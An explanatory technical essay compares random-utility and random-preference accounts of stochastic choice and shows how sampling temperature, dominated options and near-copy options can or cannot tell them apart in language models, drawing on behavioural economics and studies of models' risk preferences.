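# Using temperature and other sampling settings to test random-utility and random-preference accounts of language-model choice

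## What are random utility and random preference, and what does temperature do?

Random utility and random preference are two accounts of why a decision maker who faces the same choice many times does not always choose the same option. Economists and psychologists developed them to describe people. The same question now applies to large language models because they write by sampling. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a random draw picks one. Suppose an experimenter asks a model to choose between options A and B in 100 separate runs, with identical wording and settings, and the model picks A in 70 runs and B in 30. Its choice share for A, the fraction of runs in which it picks A, is 70%.

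On the random-utility account, the model has one set of preferences throughout. It values A somewhat above B, but noise at the moment of choice is sometimes large enough to reverse the order. On the random-preference account, the model has several preferences, one of which is drawn at random before each run, and the answer follows that preference without noise. Preferences that favour A are drawn 70% of the time.

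Both accounts yield the same 70%, but they explain the 30 answers for B differently. Under random utility, those answers are errors, and averaging over runs is the right way to find out what the model prefers. Under random preference, the model really did prefer B in those 30 runs, so averaging would combine preferences that never operate together.

### The two accounts as formulas

In the random-utility account, each option has a fixed utility u, a number for how much the decision maker values it. At every choice each option also receives a fresh, independent dose of noise, and the option with the highest total wins. For one convenient noise distribution (the Gumbel, a lopsided bell curve) the probability of choosing A has a simple form, the logit formula:

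P(A) = exp(u(A)/s) / [exp(u(A)/s) + exp(u(B)/s)]

Here s is the scale of the noise. The log-odds of A over B, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, are (u(A) − u(B))/s, the utility gap divided by the noise scale. A 70–30 split has log-odds of about 0.85, so the gap must be about 0.85 times the noise scale. The split determines only this ratio, so a gap of 0.85 with a noise scale of 1 gives the same 70% as a gap of 8.5 with a noise scale of 10.

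The random-preference account replaces the noise with a set of preferences, one of which is drawn at random. Each preference has a mixture weight, which is its probability of being drawn. The probability of choosing A is the sum of the weights of the preferences that rank A above B. For a language model, a persona is a natural candidate for what is drawn. A persona is a character or point of view that the model adopts in a given text, and it has its own preferences. A model that answers as a cautious adviser in 70 runs and as a gambler in the other 30 would produce the 70–30 split without making any errors.

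Either account can include a tremble, also called a lapse, which is a small fixed chance of answering at random, whatever the options are and however much they differ in value. With two options and a tremble of 4%, an option that the decision maker never prefers still gets 2% of the answers. Random-utility noise instead causes many reversals when the options are close in value and almost none when they are far apart.

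### Where the accounts come from

The starting point was Davidson and Marschak's (1958) observation, in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, that a person does not always repeat a choice even when the circumstances seem the same in every relevant respect. According to Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2010), in *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions*, people shown the same pair of lotteries twice usually switch their choice 15% to 30% of the time.

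The noise account is the older one. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone treated the perceived value of each option as a draw from a bell curve, with the person choosing the option that had the larger draw. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon) writes Thurstone's choice probability as a function of the gap between the two average values divided by a noise level, the standard deviation of the difference. Duncan Luce's 1959 rule gave each option a positive number and made its probability proportional to that number. Setting the number to exp(u/s) gives the logit formula. Daniel McFadden brought the logit into economics in 1974, and *Probabilizing the consumer* (Lenfant, 2018) attributes the standing of probabilistic choice models since the 1980s largely to the spread of his version. Experimental economists often call the fixed-value-plus-noise approach "Fechner", after the nineteenth-century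 founder of psychophysics.

Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed random preference in 1963, in a paper reprinted in a later collection as Becker and DeGroot (1974), *Stochastic Models of Choice Behavior*. As Loomes and colleagues describe it, a person has a range of states of mind, some more optimistic or impulsive and some more cautious, each with a slightly different preference function. The person chooses using the function that belongs to their current state of mind. Loomes and Sugden (1995) revived the idea in *Incorporating a stochastic element into decision theories*, where they compared it with two error models then in use and showed that one underlying theory of choice can generate very different hypotheses depending on how randomness enters it.

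The two hypotheses can make very different predictions about the same pair of lotteries. Lottery G offers a 50–50 chance of €20 or 5 cents, and lottery H offers a 50–50 chance of €20 or nothing. G "dominates" H because it is at least as good whatever happens. Anyone with sensible preferences, whether cautious or risk-seeking, ranks G first, so under random preference the person picks G every time. Under random utility, the two values are so close that ordinary noise can often reverse their order, and the person should pick H on a large minority of occasions.

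### Two senses of "random utility"

Economists use "random utility" in a sense broad enough to include both accounts. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) adopts a definition in which each option has a utility plus a random term, and the option with the highest total is chosen. The random terms don't have to be independent of one another, so they can vary together in a way that changes the whole preference ranking from one occasion to the next, which is random preference. This equivalence goes back to *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (Block and Marschak, 1959). For a finite list of options, and setting ties aside, any probability distribution over rankings can be written as a random utility rule in the broad sense, and vice versa. From here on, "random utility" has only its narrow meaning, in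 which each option has one fixed utility and fresh independent noise is added at every choice.

Even the narrow version has a translation into rankings. Say a decision maker follows the logit formula with three options and chooses A, B and C with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%. Build a ranking by drawing the top option with those probabilities, then drawing the runner-up from the remaining two by the same rule. The ranking A, B, C then has probability 0.5 × 0.3/0.5, or 30%, and the full list is:

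| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30.0% |
| A, C, B | 20.0% |
| B, A, C | 21.4% |
| B, C, A | 8.6% |
| C, A, B | 12.5% |
| C, B, A | 7.5% |

Suppose a second decision maker has no noise, but draws one of these six rankings before each choice and follows it. This decision maker behaves exactly like the first. The two also match on pairs, since the rankings that place A above B add up to 62.5%, and the logit formula gives 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), which is also 62.5%. We therefore could not tell the two apart from choices among A, B and C under one fixed setting, however many we collected.

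Any random-utility model with independent noise can be rewritten as a random-preference model, but many sets of rankings produce choices that independent noise cannot. In an old example retold by He and Natenzon, a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child is then offered a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child always chooses it over the plain bicycle, but still cannot decide between it and the pony. Random utility with independent noise has trouble explaining this. If the plain bicycle and the pony are equal in value, and the bell adds enough value to outweigh the noise every time, then the child should also always choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony. Random preference can explain both patterns, because half of the child's rankings can put the pony first and half the bicycles, while all of them put the bicycle with the bell above the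 plain one.

He and Natenzon describe an experiment on 21 Caltech undergraduates in which the experimenters adjusted a risky and a safer lottery until each student was about equally likely to choose either. Students chose a third lottery, which dominated the safer one, 95% of the time over the safer lottery but only 78% of the time over the risky one. With independent noise of one fixed size, the two percentages should have been about equal.

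A defender of the noise account can reply that Thurstone's model already allows the noise on similar options to be correlated, so that it largely cancels when a person compares two bicycles but not when the person compares a bicycle with a pony. This change fits the data but gives up independence. With enough such changes, the noise account becomes random utility in the broad sense, which is indistinguishable from random preference. Choice shares from a single setting can therefore rule out the strict version of random utility in some cases, but they are poor evidence for deciding between the two accounts. It would be better to vary something that should affect noise and preferences differently, and measure how choices change.

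### What experiments on people could and could not do

Dominance gave the first good way to tell the two accounts apart. In Loomes and Sugden's (1998) *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, 92 people made 45 choices between lotteries, each twice. In 40 of the pairs neither lottery dominated, and people switched in 676 of 3,680 cases, or 18.4%. In the other five pairs one lottery was better outright, usually because it had a 5-point higher chance of the best prize and a 5-point lower chance of the worst. People chose the worse lottery in these pairs 13 times in 920, or about 1.4%. A switch and a wrong choice are not quite the same measure, but independent slips at 1.4% would cause switching in fewer than 3% of repeated pairs. The lotteries in the dominance pairs were mostly closer in expected value than the others, so noise should have caused more reversals there, but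 it caused hardly any. Random preference alone doesn't fit the data either, because it allows no violations of dominance and there were 13.

*A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice* (Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, 2002) fitted the rival models to the data from this experiment (two samples of 46 people, with each person facing 90 pairwise choices). It compared combinations of random preference, Fechner noise and a constant tremble, paired with two theories of how people value lotteries. Standard expected utility weights the utility of each prize by its probability, while rank-dependent theory lets people distort the probabilities according to how each prize ranks among the others. Random preference plus a tremble, combined with rank-dependent theory, fitted best. Trembles became rarer as people gained experience. A tremble is a random answer, which picks the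 worse lottery half the time, so the 1.4% rate of wrong choices in the dominance questions suggests that trembles could be as rare as roughly 3% of answers.

People may spot a dominated lottery and rule it out before weighing their options, in which case the low violation rate reveals little about the noise in ordinary choices. To address this possibility, a 2010 experiment by Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues asked people to value lotteries both as a sure sum of money and as a probability of winning €120. The two accounts make different predictions when a risky lottery is compared with a safer one that has a lower average payout. If answers vary because the perceived value of a lottery is noisy, the lottery with the noisier value should get the more scattered answers on both measures. If answers vary because the person's appetite for risk fluctuates, answers should be more scattered for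 the risky lottery when given in sure money, and for the safer lottery when given in chances of €120. Loomes and colleagues concluded that the usual noise assumptions are inappropriate for such experiments. They also found systematic cycles in people's underlying preferences, which no error model explains. This finding is in tension with their own derivation, which assumed preferences without cycles.

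None of these experimenters could set the noise level. At best, they could shrink the utility gap and hope that the noise stayed the same. For example, a person might choose first between €30 for certain and an 80% chance of €45, then between a 25% chance of €30 and a 20% chance of €45. The second pair divides every probability in the first by four, so the utility gap also falls to a quarter for someone who maximises expected utility. Under random utility with logit noise, a person who chooses the €30 option 70% of the time in the first pair has log-odds of 0.85 there and 0.21 in the second, so the share drops to about 55%. Under random preference, each drawn preference ranks the options the same way in both pairs, so the share stays at 70%.

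This test depends on people being expected-utility maximisers, and there is a long-standing case that they are not. People tend to take the sure thing in the first pair and the long shot in the second, an anomaly known as the common ratio effect. A survey that Echenique and Tserenjigmid cite found evidence consistent with it in 78% of 143 studies. So a fall from 70% to 55% could come from noise, or from a real change in what people want once neither option is certain. Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose counting the effect only when the majority choice flips, which the usual symmetrical noise cannot cause. By that standard, 41% of the 143 studies show the effect and 7% show its reverse. The conclusion about preferences depends heavily on the assumption about noise, because the experimenter cannot observe either one separately.

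### Tokens, logits and temperature

A language model does come with a dial. It produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, one at a time. At each step it reads the prefix, all the text that precedes the token about to be written, and computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, and temperature, written T, is the number by which the software divides the logits first. If z(i) is the logit of token i, then

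P(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j. Take the model from the opening example, have it answer with the single token "A" or "B", and let the logits be 5.00 for A and 4.15 for B, with every other token too low to matter. At T = 1 the gap of 0.85 gives A a probability of 70%. At T = 0.5 the gap doubles to 1.70 and A rises to 85%. At T = 2 it halves to 0.425 and A falls to 60%. As T approaches zero the likeliest token takes everything (software treats a setting of exactly zero as an instruction to pick the top token), and as T grows very large the probabilities even out.

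The formula is the logit choice rule with logits in place of utilities and T in place of the noise scale s. The log-odds of choosing A over B are (z(A) − z(B))/T for the language model and (u(A) − u(B))/s under the logit rule. Formally, then, the sampling step is a random-utility chooser whose noise level the experimenter can set, but this leaves open what the logits represent. A logit gap of 0.85 might reflect one mild preference for A, or it might reflect a weighted combination of several personas that disagree.

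Still, the experimenter knows the exact value of T and can change it without changing the question, the options or the model's weights. Experiments in which students chose between lotteries offered no comparable control. Many systems also offer a setting called top-p, which restricts sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both settings normally apply to every token the model writes, so if the model reasons in writing before answering, changing the temperature also alters that reasoning.

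## What does each account predict when temperature changes?

Temperature gives a clean comparison of the two accounts only if it changes only the noise at the moment of choice. We assume for now that the model's preferences and their mixture weights stay the same at every temperature, because this gives the simplest version of each prediction. The assumption can fail for one-token answers, because the logits may already average over several personas before they are divided by the temperature. It can also fail for written reasoning, because temperature affects which persona the model adopts as it reasons.

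Random utility depends on the size of the gap between two options, while random preference depends only on which option ranks higher. *Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) describes additive-noise models as cardinal and random-preference models as random but not cardinal. Human evidence on whether the size of the gap matters is mixed. The paper cites a 2017 experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which most people sometimes switched between lotteries on repeated trials, but the estimated difference in expected utility had no statistically significant relation to how often they switched. Changing the temperature tests this more directly, because it shrinks or stretches every gap without changing the order of the options.

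### The two basic curves

Under random utility, temperature divides the log-odds, which is the same as raising the odds to the power 1/T. A share of 0.70 at T = 1 means odds of 7 to 3. Lowering T to 0.5 squares the odds and raises the share to 0.845, while raising T to 2 takes their square root and lowers the share to 0.604. As T falls to zero, the share tends to 1.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that the softmax sampling step is exactly equivalent to adding an independent Gumbel shock, multiplied by the temperature T, to every logit and picking the largest total. Doubling the temperature therefore doubles every shock.

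Under pure random preference, changing the temperature does not change the choice shares, because there is no random shock to utility for temperature to scale. The model draws a preference that favours A with probability 0.7 and then follows it, so A's share is 0.70 at every temperature from T = 0.25 to T = 4.

### Noise inside each preference

It is not very plausible that people's choices vary only because their preferences change or only because they make errors, and there is no obvious reason to expect either of a language model. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, separate these two sources of variation. Preference noise changes what a person wants, for example through a shift in mood or attitude to risk. Response noise enters after the person has valued the options, through miscalculation or inattention, and it overturns a preference more often when the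 options are close in value. They argue that people have both, and in their model a person first draws a preference and then chooses by applying the logit formula to it.

The same combined model works here. Let S(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the function that turns log-odds x into a probability. If preference k has mixture weight w(k) and favours A over B by a gap of g(k) logits (negative if it favours B), then

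P(A) = Σ w(k) × S(g(k)/T)

where the sum runs over all the preferences in the set. Economists know this as a mixture of logits, or random coefficients logit. In *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023), each draw is an arrow whose direction encodes the person's taste and whose length encodes how little noise there is. Under our assumption, raising the temperature shortens all the arrows by the same factor without turning any of them.

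Suppose a persona that prefers A by 4 logits appears 70% of the time, and one that prefers B by 4 logits appears the other 30%. The table compares this mixture with the two basic curves and with random utility plus a 4% tremble.

| Temperature | Random utility | Pure random preference | Combined model | Random utility with 4% tremble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.967 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.949 |
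| 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.831 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.692 |
| 2 | 0.604 | 0.700 | 0.652 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.553 | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.551 |

Random utility and the combined model make clearly different predictions only at low temperatures. At T = 0.25 their predicted shares are 27 points apart. With 100 runs the standard error of a share is at most 5 points, so a single question could be enough to distinguish them. At T = 4 the predicted shares are only 4 points apart, and it would take about 600 runs for that difference to reach twice the standard error. Pure random preference still stands out at high temperatures, but only because it allows no response noise.

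The two limits of the formula explain the pattern. As T approaches zero, each persona picks its favourite every time, so the share settles at the total weight of the personas that favour A. When T is large, S(x) is close to 1/2 + x/4, so the share is close to 1/2 plus the average gap divided by 4T. The average gap in our example is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 4, or 1.6 logits. A model with one fixed utility gap of 1.6 would have a share of 0.599 at T = 4 and 0.550 at T = 8, while the mixture has 0.592 and 0.549. An experimenter who measured only at high temperatures would find that a single utility gap fits nearly perfectly, and could not tell that neither persona has that gap.

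What counts as a low temperature depends on the strength of the personas' preferences. If the gaps are 1 logit instead of 4, the same shares occur at a quarter of the temperature, so the share is 0.592 at T = 1 and reaches 0.693 only at T = 0.25. An experiment that went no lower than T = 1 would miss the plateau, and its curve would look like ordinary noise.

### When the majority changes sides

In the combined model, changing the temperature can also change which option is chosen more often. Suppose 60% of draws favour A by 1 logit and 40% favour B by 4 logits. At T = 0.25 the share for A is 0.589, because more draws favour A. At T = 1 it is 0.446, because noise overturns many of the mild preferences for A and hardly any of the strong preferences for B. This can't happen under a single fixed utility, since dividing the log-odds by a positive number never changes their sign. The majority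 test of Echenique and Tserenjigmid relies on the same property of symmetrical noise.

Bhatia and Loomes give an example with human-style preferences. A person chooses between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10, and values an amount of money at that amount raised to the power α. An α below 1 makes the person cautious. If α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4 from one occasion to the next, the person prefers the sure $5 on 60% of occasions. But with moderate response noise, the person picks the gamble 53% of the time. The utility gaps are larger when α is above 1 than when it is below 1, so noise overturns the cautious preferences more often.

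Bhatia and Loomes conclude that the most frequent choice is not a safe guide to a person's underlying preference. It is hard to go much further with human subjects, because nobody can switch off their response noise and watch the gamble's share fall from 53% to 40%. If our assumption held, lowering the temperature would switch off that noise in a language model. A share that crosses 0.5 as temperature changes would therefore be strong evidence for a mixture, but the lack of a crossing would be weak evidence against one, because in many mixtures (including the 70–30 example in the table) the share never crosses 0.5.

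### Trembles, and which questions to ask

A tremble of size e changes any of these shares from P to (1 − e)P + e/2. Under random utility with a tremble of 4%, the share for A levels off at 0.98 at low temperatures instead of approaching 1. A tremble this small matters little for the 70–30 question, as the last column of the table shows. But a model that always prefers A and answers at random 60% of the time has a share of 0.4 + 0.3, or 0.70, at every temperature. A flat curve on one question could therefore come from several preferences or from one preference and a lot of random answering.

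A question whose share is exactly 0.5 at T = 1 can't distinguish the two accounts. Its log-odds are zero and stay zero at every temperature, so random utility always predicts 0.5, as does a model that draws two opposed preferences equally often. Questions close to 0.5 are almost as uninformative. Under random utility, a share of 0.52 rises only to 0.579 at T = 0.25, and distinguishing that from 0.52 takes nearly 300 runs. Halving the temperature has its largest effect on a share that starts near 0.75, which rises by 15 points, while a share of 0.95 can rise by at most 5.

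In experiments on people, researchers often use options that a subject finds hard to choose between, because those produce the most inconsistency. Such options are unsuitable for a temperature test, because a set of questions whose choice probabilities averaged 0.5 could show a flat curve under either account.

### Options that nobody should choose

The accounts also make different predictions about dominated options. Under pure random preference, the model never chooses a dominated option at any temperature, because every sensible preference ranks it below the better one. Under random utility, the dominated option's share depends on the temperature and the gap between the options. If the better option leads by 3 logits, the worse one's share is 0.047 at T = 1, 0.182 at T = 2 and 0.321 at T = 4. A tremble gives it the same share at every temperature, which would be 0.30 for the 60% tremble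 described above. That share is large enough to reveal a tremble that could go unnoticed in a flat 70–30 curve.

Response noise inside a mixture also produces dominated choices. If every persona prefers the better option by 3 logits, the combined model gives the dominated option the same shares as random utility does, 0.047 at temperature 1 and 0.182 at temperature 2. Dominated options therefore test for response noise, but they don't show whether there is one preference behind the noise or several, so they need to be used together with questions like the 70–30 one. If the dominated option's share rises with temperature while the shares on the 70–30 question stay level at low temperatures, the combined model explains both results and neither pure account does.

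Human choices also seem to require the combined model. Bhatia and Loomes point out that response noise alone predicts too many violations of dominance and preference noise alone predicts none, so neither fits the human evidence. They also cite model-fitting studies in which the best fits required both sources of noise.

Buchanan and Foster tested dominance in language models with menus of investments, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. The twelve models scored at or near 100%. A model passes if it gives the better investment a higher probability than the worse one, so a model that split 55–45 in favor of the better investment on every menu would score 100%. The result shows that the models rank dominated investments correctly, but not how often they would choose them, which is what the two accounts disagree about.

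### Adding a near-copy

The third prediction needs three options. As before, A has probability 0.70 and B has 0.30, but now we add A′, which is the same as A in every way that matters. Under the logit formula, the ratio between any two options' probabilities doesn't depend on the other options available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and according to *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), the logit is the only random-utility model that has it. The logit therefore puts A, A′ and B in the ratio 7 : 7 : 3, so B falls from 0.30 to 0.176. Under pure random preference, the people or personas who liked A split between A and A′, and B stays at 0.30.

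The problem is old in economics, where the standard version (credited to Gérard Debreu in 1960) involves buses of different colours. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) applies it to preferences over text. In its example, half of a population prefers the answer "dog" and half prefers "cat", and then "feline" becomes a third option. A logit model takes some of the new answer's share from "dog", while a model with two fixed types, dog-lovers and cat-lovers, leaves "dog" at one half. All models with independent noise of unlimited range fail in the same way as the logit, because "dog" now has to beat two separate draws instead of one, so its share must fall.

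This test, too, works better at low or moderate temperatures. In the combined model with gaps of 4 logits, adding A′ at T = 1 lowers B's share only from 0.307 to 0.296. At T = 4, B's share falls from 0.408 to 0.282, similar to the fall from 0.447 to 0.288 under random utility. A persona with a lot of response noise behaves like any other noisy chooser, so a near-copy takes answers from the persona's favourite option.

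Adding an option also changes the prompt, so the model computes new logits. Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was worse than both existing ones and found that it could shift the strength of preference between the original two. Neither account predicts this, at least if the options keep their values when the menu grows. A change in B's share after adding A′ could therefore occur because A′ is a near-copy of A, which the two accounts treat differently, or simply because the menu is longer. Adding a plainly worse option in a separate condition would give some idea of how large the menu effect is.

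### Comparing fitted preferences across temperatures

Researchers often summarise many choices in a single number, such as a coefficient of risk aversion. Fitting that number separately at each temperature to see whether it changes can mislead, for a reason economists found in their work on people. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018) considers a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. It uses a standard utility function, m^(1−ω)/(1−ω) for an amount of money m, in which a higher ω means more aversion to risk. A person with ω of about 0.19 is indifferent, and anyone more risk-averse prefers the $5.

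With additive logit noise, the probability of choosing the gamble falls until ω reaches 0.75 and then starts to rise, although one would expect it to keep falling. This happens because this utility function squeezes the values of all amounts above $1 towards zero as ω grows. The gap between the two options shrinks too, so noise of a constant size matters more, and a very cautious person chooses almost at random. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the same thing happens for every pair in which one gamble is riskier and neither dominates, under the two most common utility functions for risk. Under random preference, the randomness acts on ω itself, so the probability of choosing the gamble is the chance of drawing an ω below 0.19, which falls steadily as the typical ω rises.

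As a result, a single share can fit two people with very different risk aversion. If the noise scale is 1, a 35% share for the gamble fits an ω of either about 0.30 or about 2.25. Estimates can also depend on the account. Using choices by 253 people in Denmark, Apesteguia and Ballester estimated an average ω of 0.66 with additive noise and 0.75 with random preferences. Among the most risk-averse subjects, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, respectively.

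If a model's true ω is 0.30, raising T from 1 to 2 increases its share for the gamble from 35% to 42%. An analyst who still assumes a noise scale of 1 will infer from the new share that ω is either about 0.24 or about 3.9. The model will appear to have become a little bolder or much more cautious, even though its preference hasn't changed. The turning point stays at 0.75 because it depends only on the utility gap, which temperature rescales by the same factor for every ω.

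In a reply, *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model*, Conte and Hey (2018) argued that this problem largely disappears if the analyst estimates the noise scale together with ω, using enough different questions. They simulated 1,000 sets of choices with additive noise and a true ω of 0.661. Fitting the additive-noise model to these choices gave an average estimate of 0.661, while fitting the random-preference model gave 0.696. When random preferences with a true average ω of 0.752 generated the choices, the additive-noise model gave 0.676. In both cases, the model that generated the choices also fitted them better. Conte and Hey added, reasonably, that a lower estimate from the additive-noise model doesn't prove bias when the true value is unknown.

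Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept much of the criticism but think Apesteguia and Ballester's requirement is too strict. Imagine two lotteries with the same one-third chance of a poor prize of 4. Otherwise, one pays 10 and the other pays 9 or 12 with equal chances. An extremely cautious person looks mostly at the worst outcome, which is the same in both, and so is close to indifferent. A moderately cautious person has a stronger preference for the safer lottery. Choices can therefore sensibly become more random at extreme levels of caution. Keffert and Schweizer require a steady relation between risk aversion and choice only for pairs in which the strength of preference, measured in money, rises steadily with risk aversion. Some additive-noise models pass this weaker test, including one they construct by applying the noise to amounts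 of money, but the standard model, which adds noise to expected utility, still fails.

Their reanalysis of the Danish data bears most directly on temperature. When they fitted the standard model with a single noise scale for everyone, the estimates of risk aversion were compressed into the range −1 to 1. Giving each person a separate noise scale changed the estimate by more than 0.2 for 164 of the 253 people and brought the results mostly into line with the other models. The people in this analysis correspond to runs at different temperatures. Pooling answers from T = 0.5 and T = 2 under a single noise scale would repeat the mistake, although here the experimenter knows how much the sampling noise differs. Conte and Hey (2026), in *REDRUM*, reach a compatible conclusion from simulations. They find that rescaling all the questions by a common factor does no harm if the analyst estimates the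 noise scale, but that forcing one noise scale on questions with different scales can distort the results.

Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem by using a different utility function. They value an investment at μ − βR, where μ is its expected return, R is the average of its squared return, and β measures risk aversion. Temperature divides the fitted effects of μ and R by the same number, so it cancels in the ratio they use to estimate β. They say that varying the temperature would therefore add nothing to the estimate, and they hold it at 1.

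That is correct if the model has one fixed utility, and we can use it to test whether the model does. Under random utility, β should be the same at every temperature, and the fitted effect of μ should halve whenever T doubles. Under a mixture, β can change with temperature. Suppose 70% of draws have a β of 1 and 30% have a β of 5, with returns counting equally in both. At low temperatures, the model's choices follow the majority of draws, so it is evenly split only on investments where a β of 1 is indifferent. At high temperatures, its choices depend on the average utility gap across draws, so the point of indifference moves to the average β, which is 2.2. An investment that a model picks 70% of the time at a low temperature can therefore become a minority choice at a high one.

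Fitting a single β at one temperature would hide all this. For human choice, Bhatia and Loomes simulate people whose attitude to risk fluctuates and then fit a model that assumes it is constant. In the fitted model, people who are risk-neutral on average look risk-averse, and the most risk-averse people look less risk-averse than they are.

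## Can temperature separate the accounts when the answer is a single token?

Temperature cannot separate the accounts when the prompt is fixed and the model states its choice with a single token. How often the model picks each option at any one temperature determines how often it picks each at all the others. These rates always change with temperature in the way random utility predicts, even if the model's probabilities blend several conflicting preferences.

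The proof is short. The model computes its logits from the prompt before temperature plays any part. Call the logits of the two answer tokens z(A) and z(B). When we divide one softmax probability by the other, the sum over the vocabulary cancels:

P_T(A) / P_T(B) = exp[(z(A) − z(B))/T]

At T = 1 the right-hand side is exp[z(A) − z(B)], so

P_T(A) / P_T(B) = [P_1(A) / P_1(B)]^(1/T)

The odds between two answers at temperature T are their odds at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T, regardless of how the model arrived at the logits. If the experimenter can read the logits, one pass through the network is enough to calculate the odds at every temperature, and sampling answers at other temperatures only adds sampling error.

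The flat and combined curves for random preference are based on the assumption that the model first draws a preference and that temperature then acts on the noise within it. A model that answers in a single token cannot make such a draw first, because the same prompt and weights give the same logits on every run and the only random event is the sampling of the answer.

### Sharpening an average

Several preferences can still contribute to those logits. *R²A* (2026), a paper on how models adopt personas, writes the probability of an output as the average of its probability under each persona, weighted by how probable that persona is given the prompt. This formula can hold even if the model never settles on one persona before it answers.

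In the earlier table, one persona has a weight of 70% and prefers A by 4 logits, and the other has a weight of 30% and prefers B by 4 logits. At T = 1, their average gives A a probability of 0.7 × 0.982 + 0.3 × 0.018, or 0.693. If the network does this averaging internally, its logit for A is 0.81 higher than its logit for B. Halving the temperature then squares the odds of A, from 2.26 to 5.09, which raises A's probability to 0.836. A model with a single preference and a utility gap of 0.81 would give the same probabilities at both temperatures. But if something had fixed the persona before the answer, halving the temperature would have made each persona choose its preferred option more often, and A's probability would have been 0.700.

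| Temperature | Personas averaged in the logits | Persona fixed before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.963 | 0.700 |
| 0.5 | 0.836 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.652 |
| 4 | 0.551 | 0.592 |

We apply temperature after averaging over personas in the first column, and before averaging in the second. Let p(k, A) be the probability that persona k gives to A at T = 1, and let w(k) be that persona's weight. For the first column, we raise the sum Σ w(k) × p(k, A) to the power 1/T, do the same for B, and rescale the two results to add up to 1. For the second, we raise each p(k, A) and p(k, B) to the power 1/T, rescale each persona's two results to add up to 1, and then take the weighted sum.

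The order of these steps also determines whether lowering the temperature can change which option has the majority. In the earlier example, 60% of draws favoured A by 1 logit and 40% favoured B by 4. With the persona fixed first, A's share rose from 0.446 at T = 1 to 0.589 at T = 0.25. If the logits instead encode the average of the personas' probabilities at T = 1, the same cooling increases B's lead and reduces A's share to 0.295.

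Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove a closely related result about longer texts. Sampling every token at a low temperature differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole answers, though many people assume the two are the same. A token's probability is a sum over all the ways the text could continue. Low temperature raises this sum to a power, while sharpening whole answers raises the probability of each continuation to that power before adding.

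*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example with two-token answers. The first token is "a" with probability 0.6 and "b" with probability 0.4. After "a", the model writes another "a" 90% of the time, and after "b", it writes either token half the time. Sampling token by token at T = 0.5 gives answers that start with "b" a probability of 0.16/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.308. Squaring the probabilities of the four whole answers and rescaling them gives 0.213, because the 0.4 for "b" is split between two answers with 0.2 each. The comparison with personas is inexact, since sharpening whole answers also changes the weight of each first token, whereas fixing a persona first leaves the personas' weights unchanged. But in both cases the result depends on whether adding the probabilities or sharpening them comes first.

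Even in a one-token answer, the same label can correspond to several tokens. Buchanan and Foster list seven tokens that read as "A" in the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B and eight that read as "B", ignoring spaces and capitals. They add up the probabilities of all the forms of a label, but temperature acts on each form separately. Suppose two forms of A have a probability of 0.28 each and the only form of B has 0.44. A is then chosen 56% of the time at T = 1 but only 45% at T = 0.5. This reversal happens because A's probability is split between two tokens, but it could be mistaken for strong evidence of a mixture of preferences. Checking the odds between individual tokens would reveal the mistake.

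### From logits to utilities

Buchanan and Foster use the softmax formula more ambitiously, to read a model's utilities from its logits. They start by proving that softmax sampling is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel shocks to the logits and choosing the token with the highest total. For a given value of token i's shock, the probability that every rival has a lower total is a product of Gumbel probabilities, one per rival. Averaging that product over i's shock gives 1/K, where K = Σ exp[(z(j) − z(i))/T] and the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. This equals the softmax probability of i.

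They then assume that each logit is a utility multiplied by a positive scale κ, plus a constant shared by all the tokens in the prompt. The utility of an investment is μ − βR, as before. They estimate κ and β for seven models with public weights, without using temperature. They take the logit gap between A and B on each menu and regress it on the differences in μ and R. To remove any fixed advantage of the first label, they show each menu a second time with the investments swapped and use half the difference between the two gaps. The scale κ is the coefficient on μ, and β is the coefficient on R divided by −κ.

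Buchanan and Foster did not have the same access to logits for five proprietary models. They instead gave each model 400 menus in both layouts, sampled 20 answers each time, and fitted a logit model to the choices. They again took β from the ratio of the two coefficients.

All twelve models came out as risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. This range is wide enough to change which investment a model should choose. A chooser with a β of 0.0068 is indifferent between a return of 6% with a standard deviation of 10% and a return of 10% with a standard deviation of 25%. Qwen 3 8B, at 0.003, should take the riskier investment, and Ministral 3 8B, at 0.011, the safer one.

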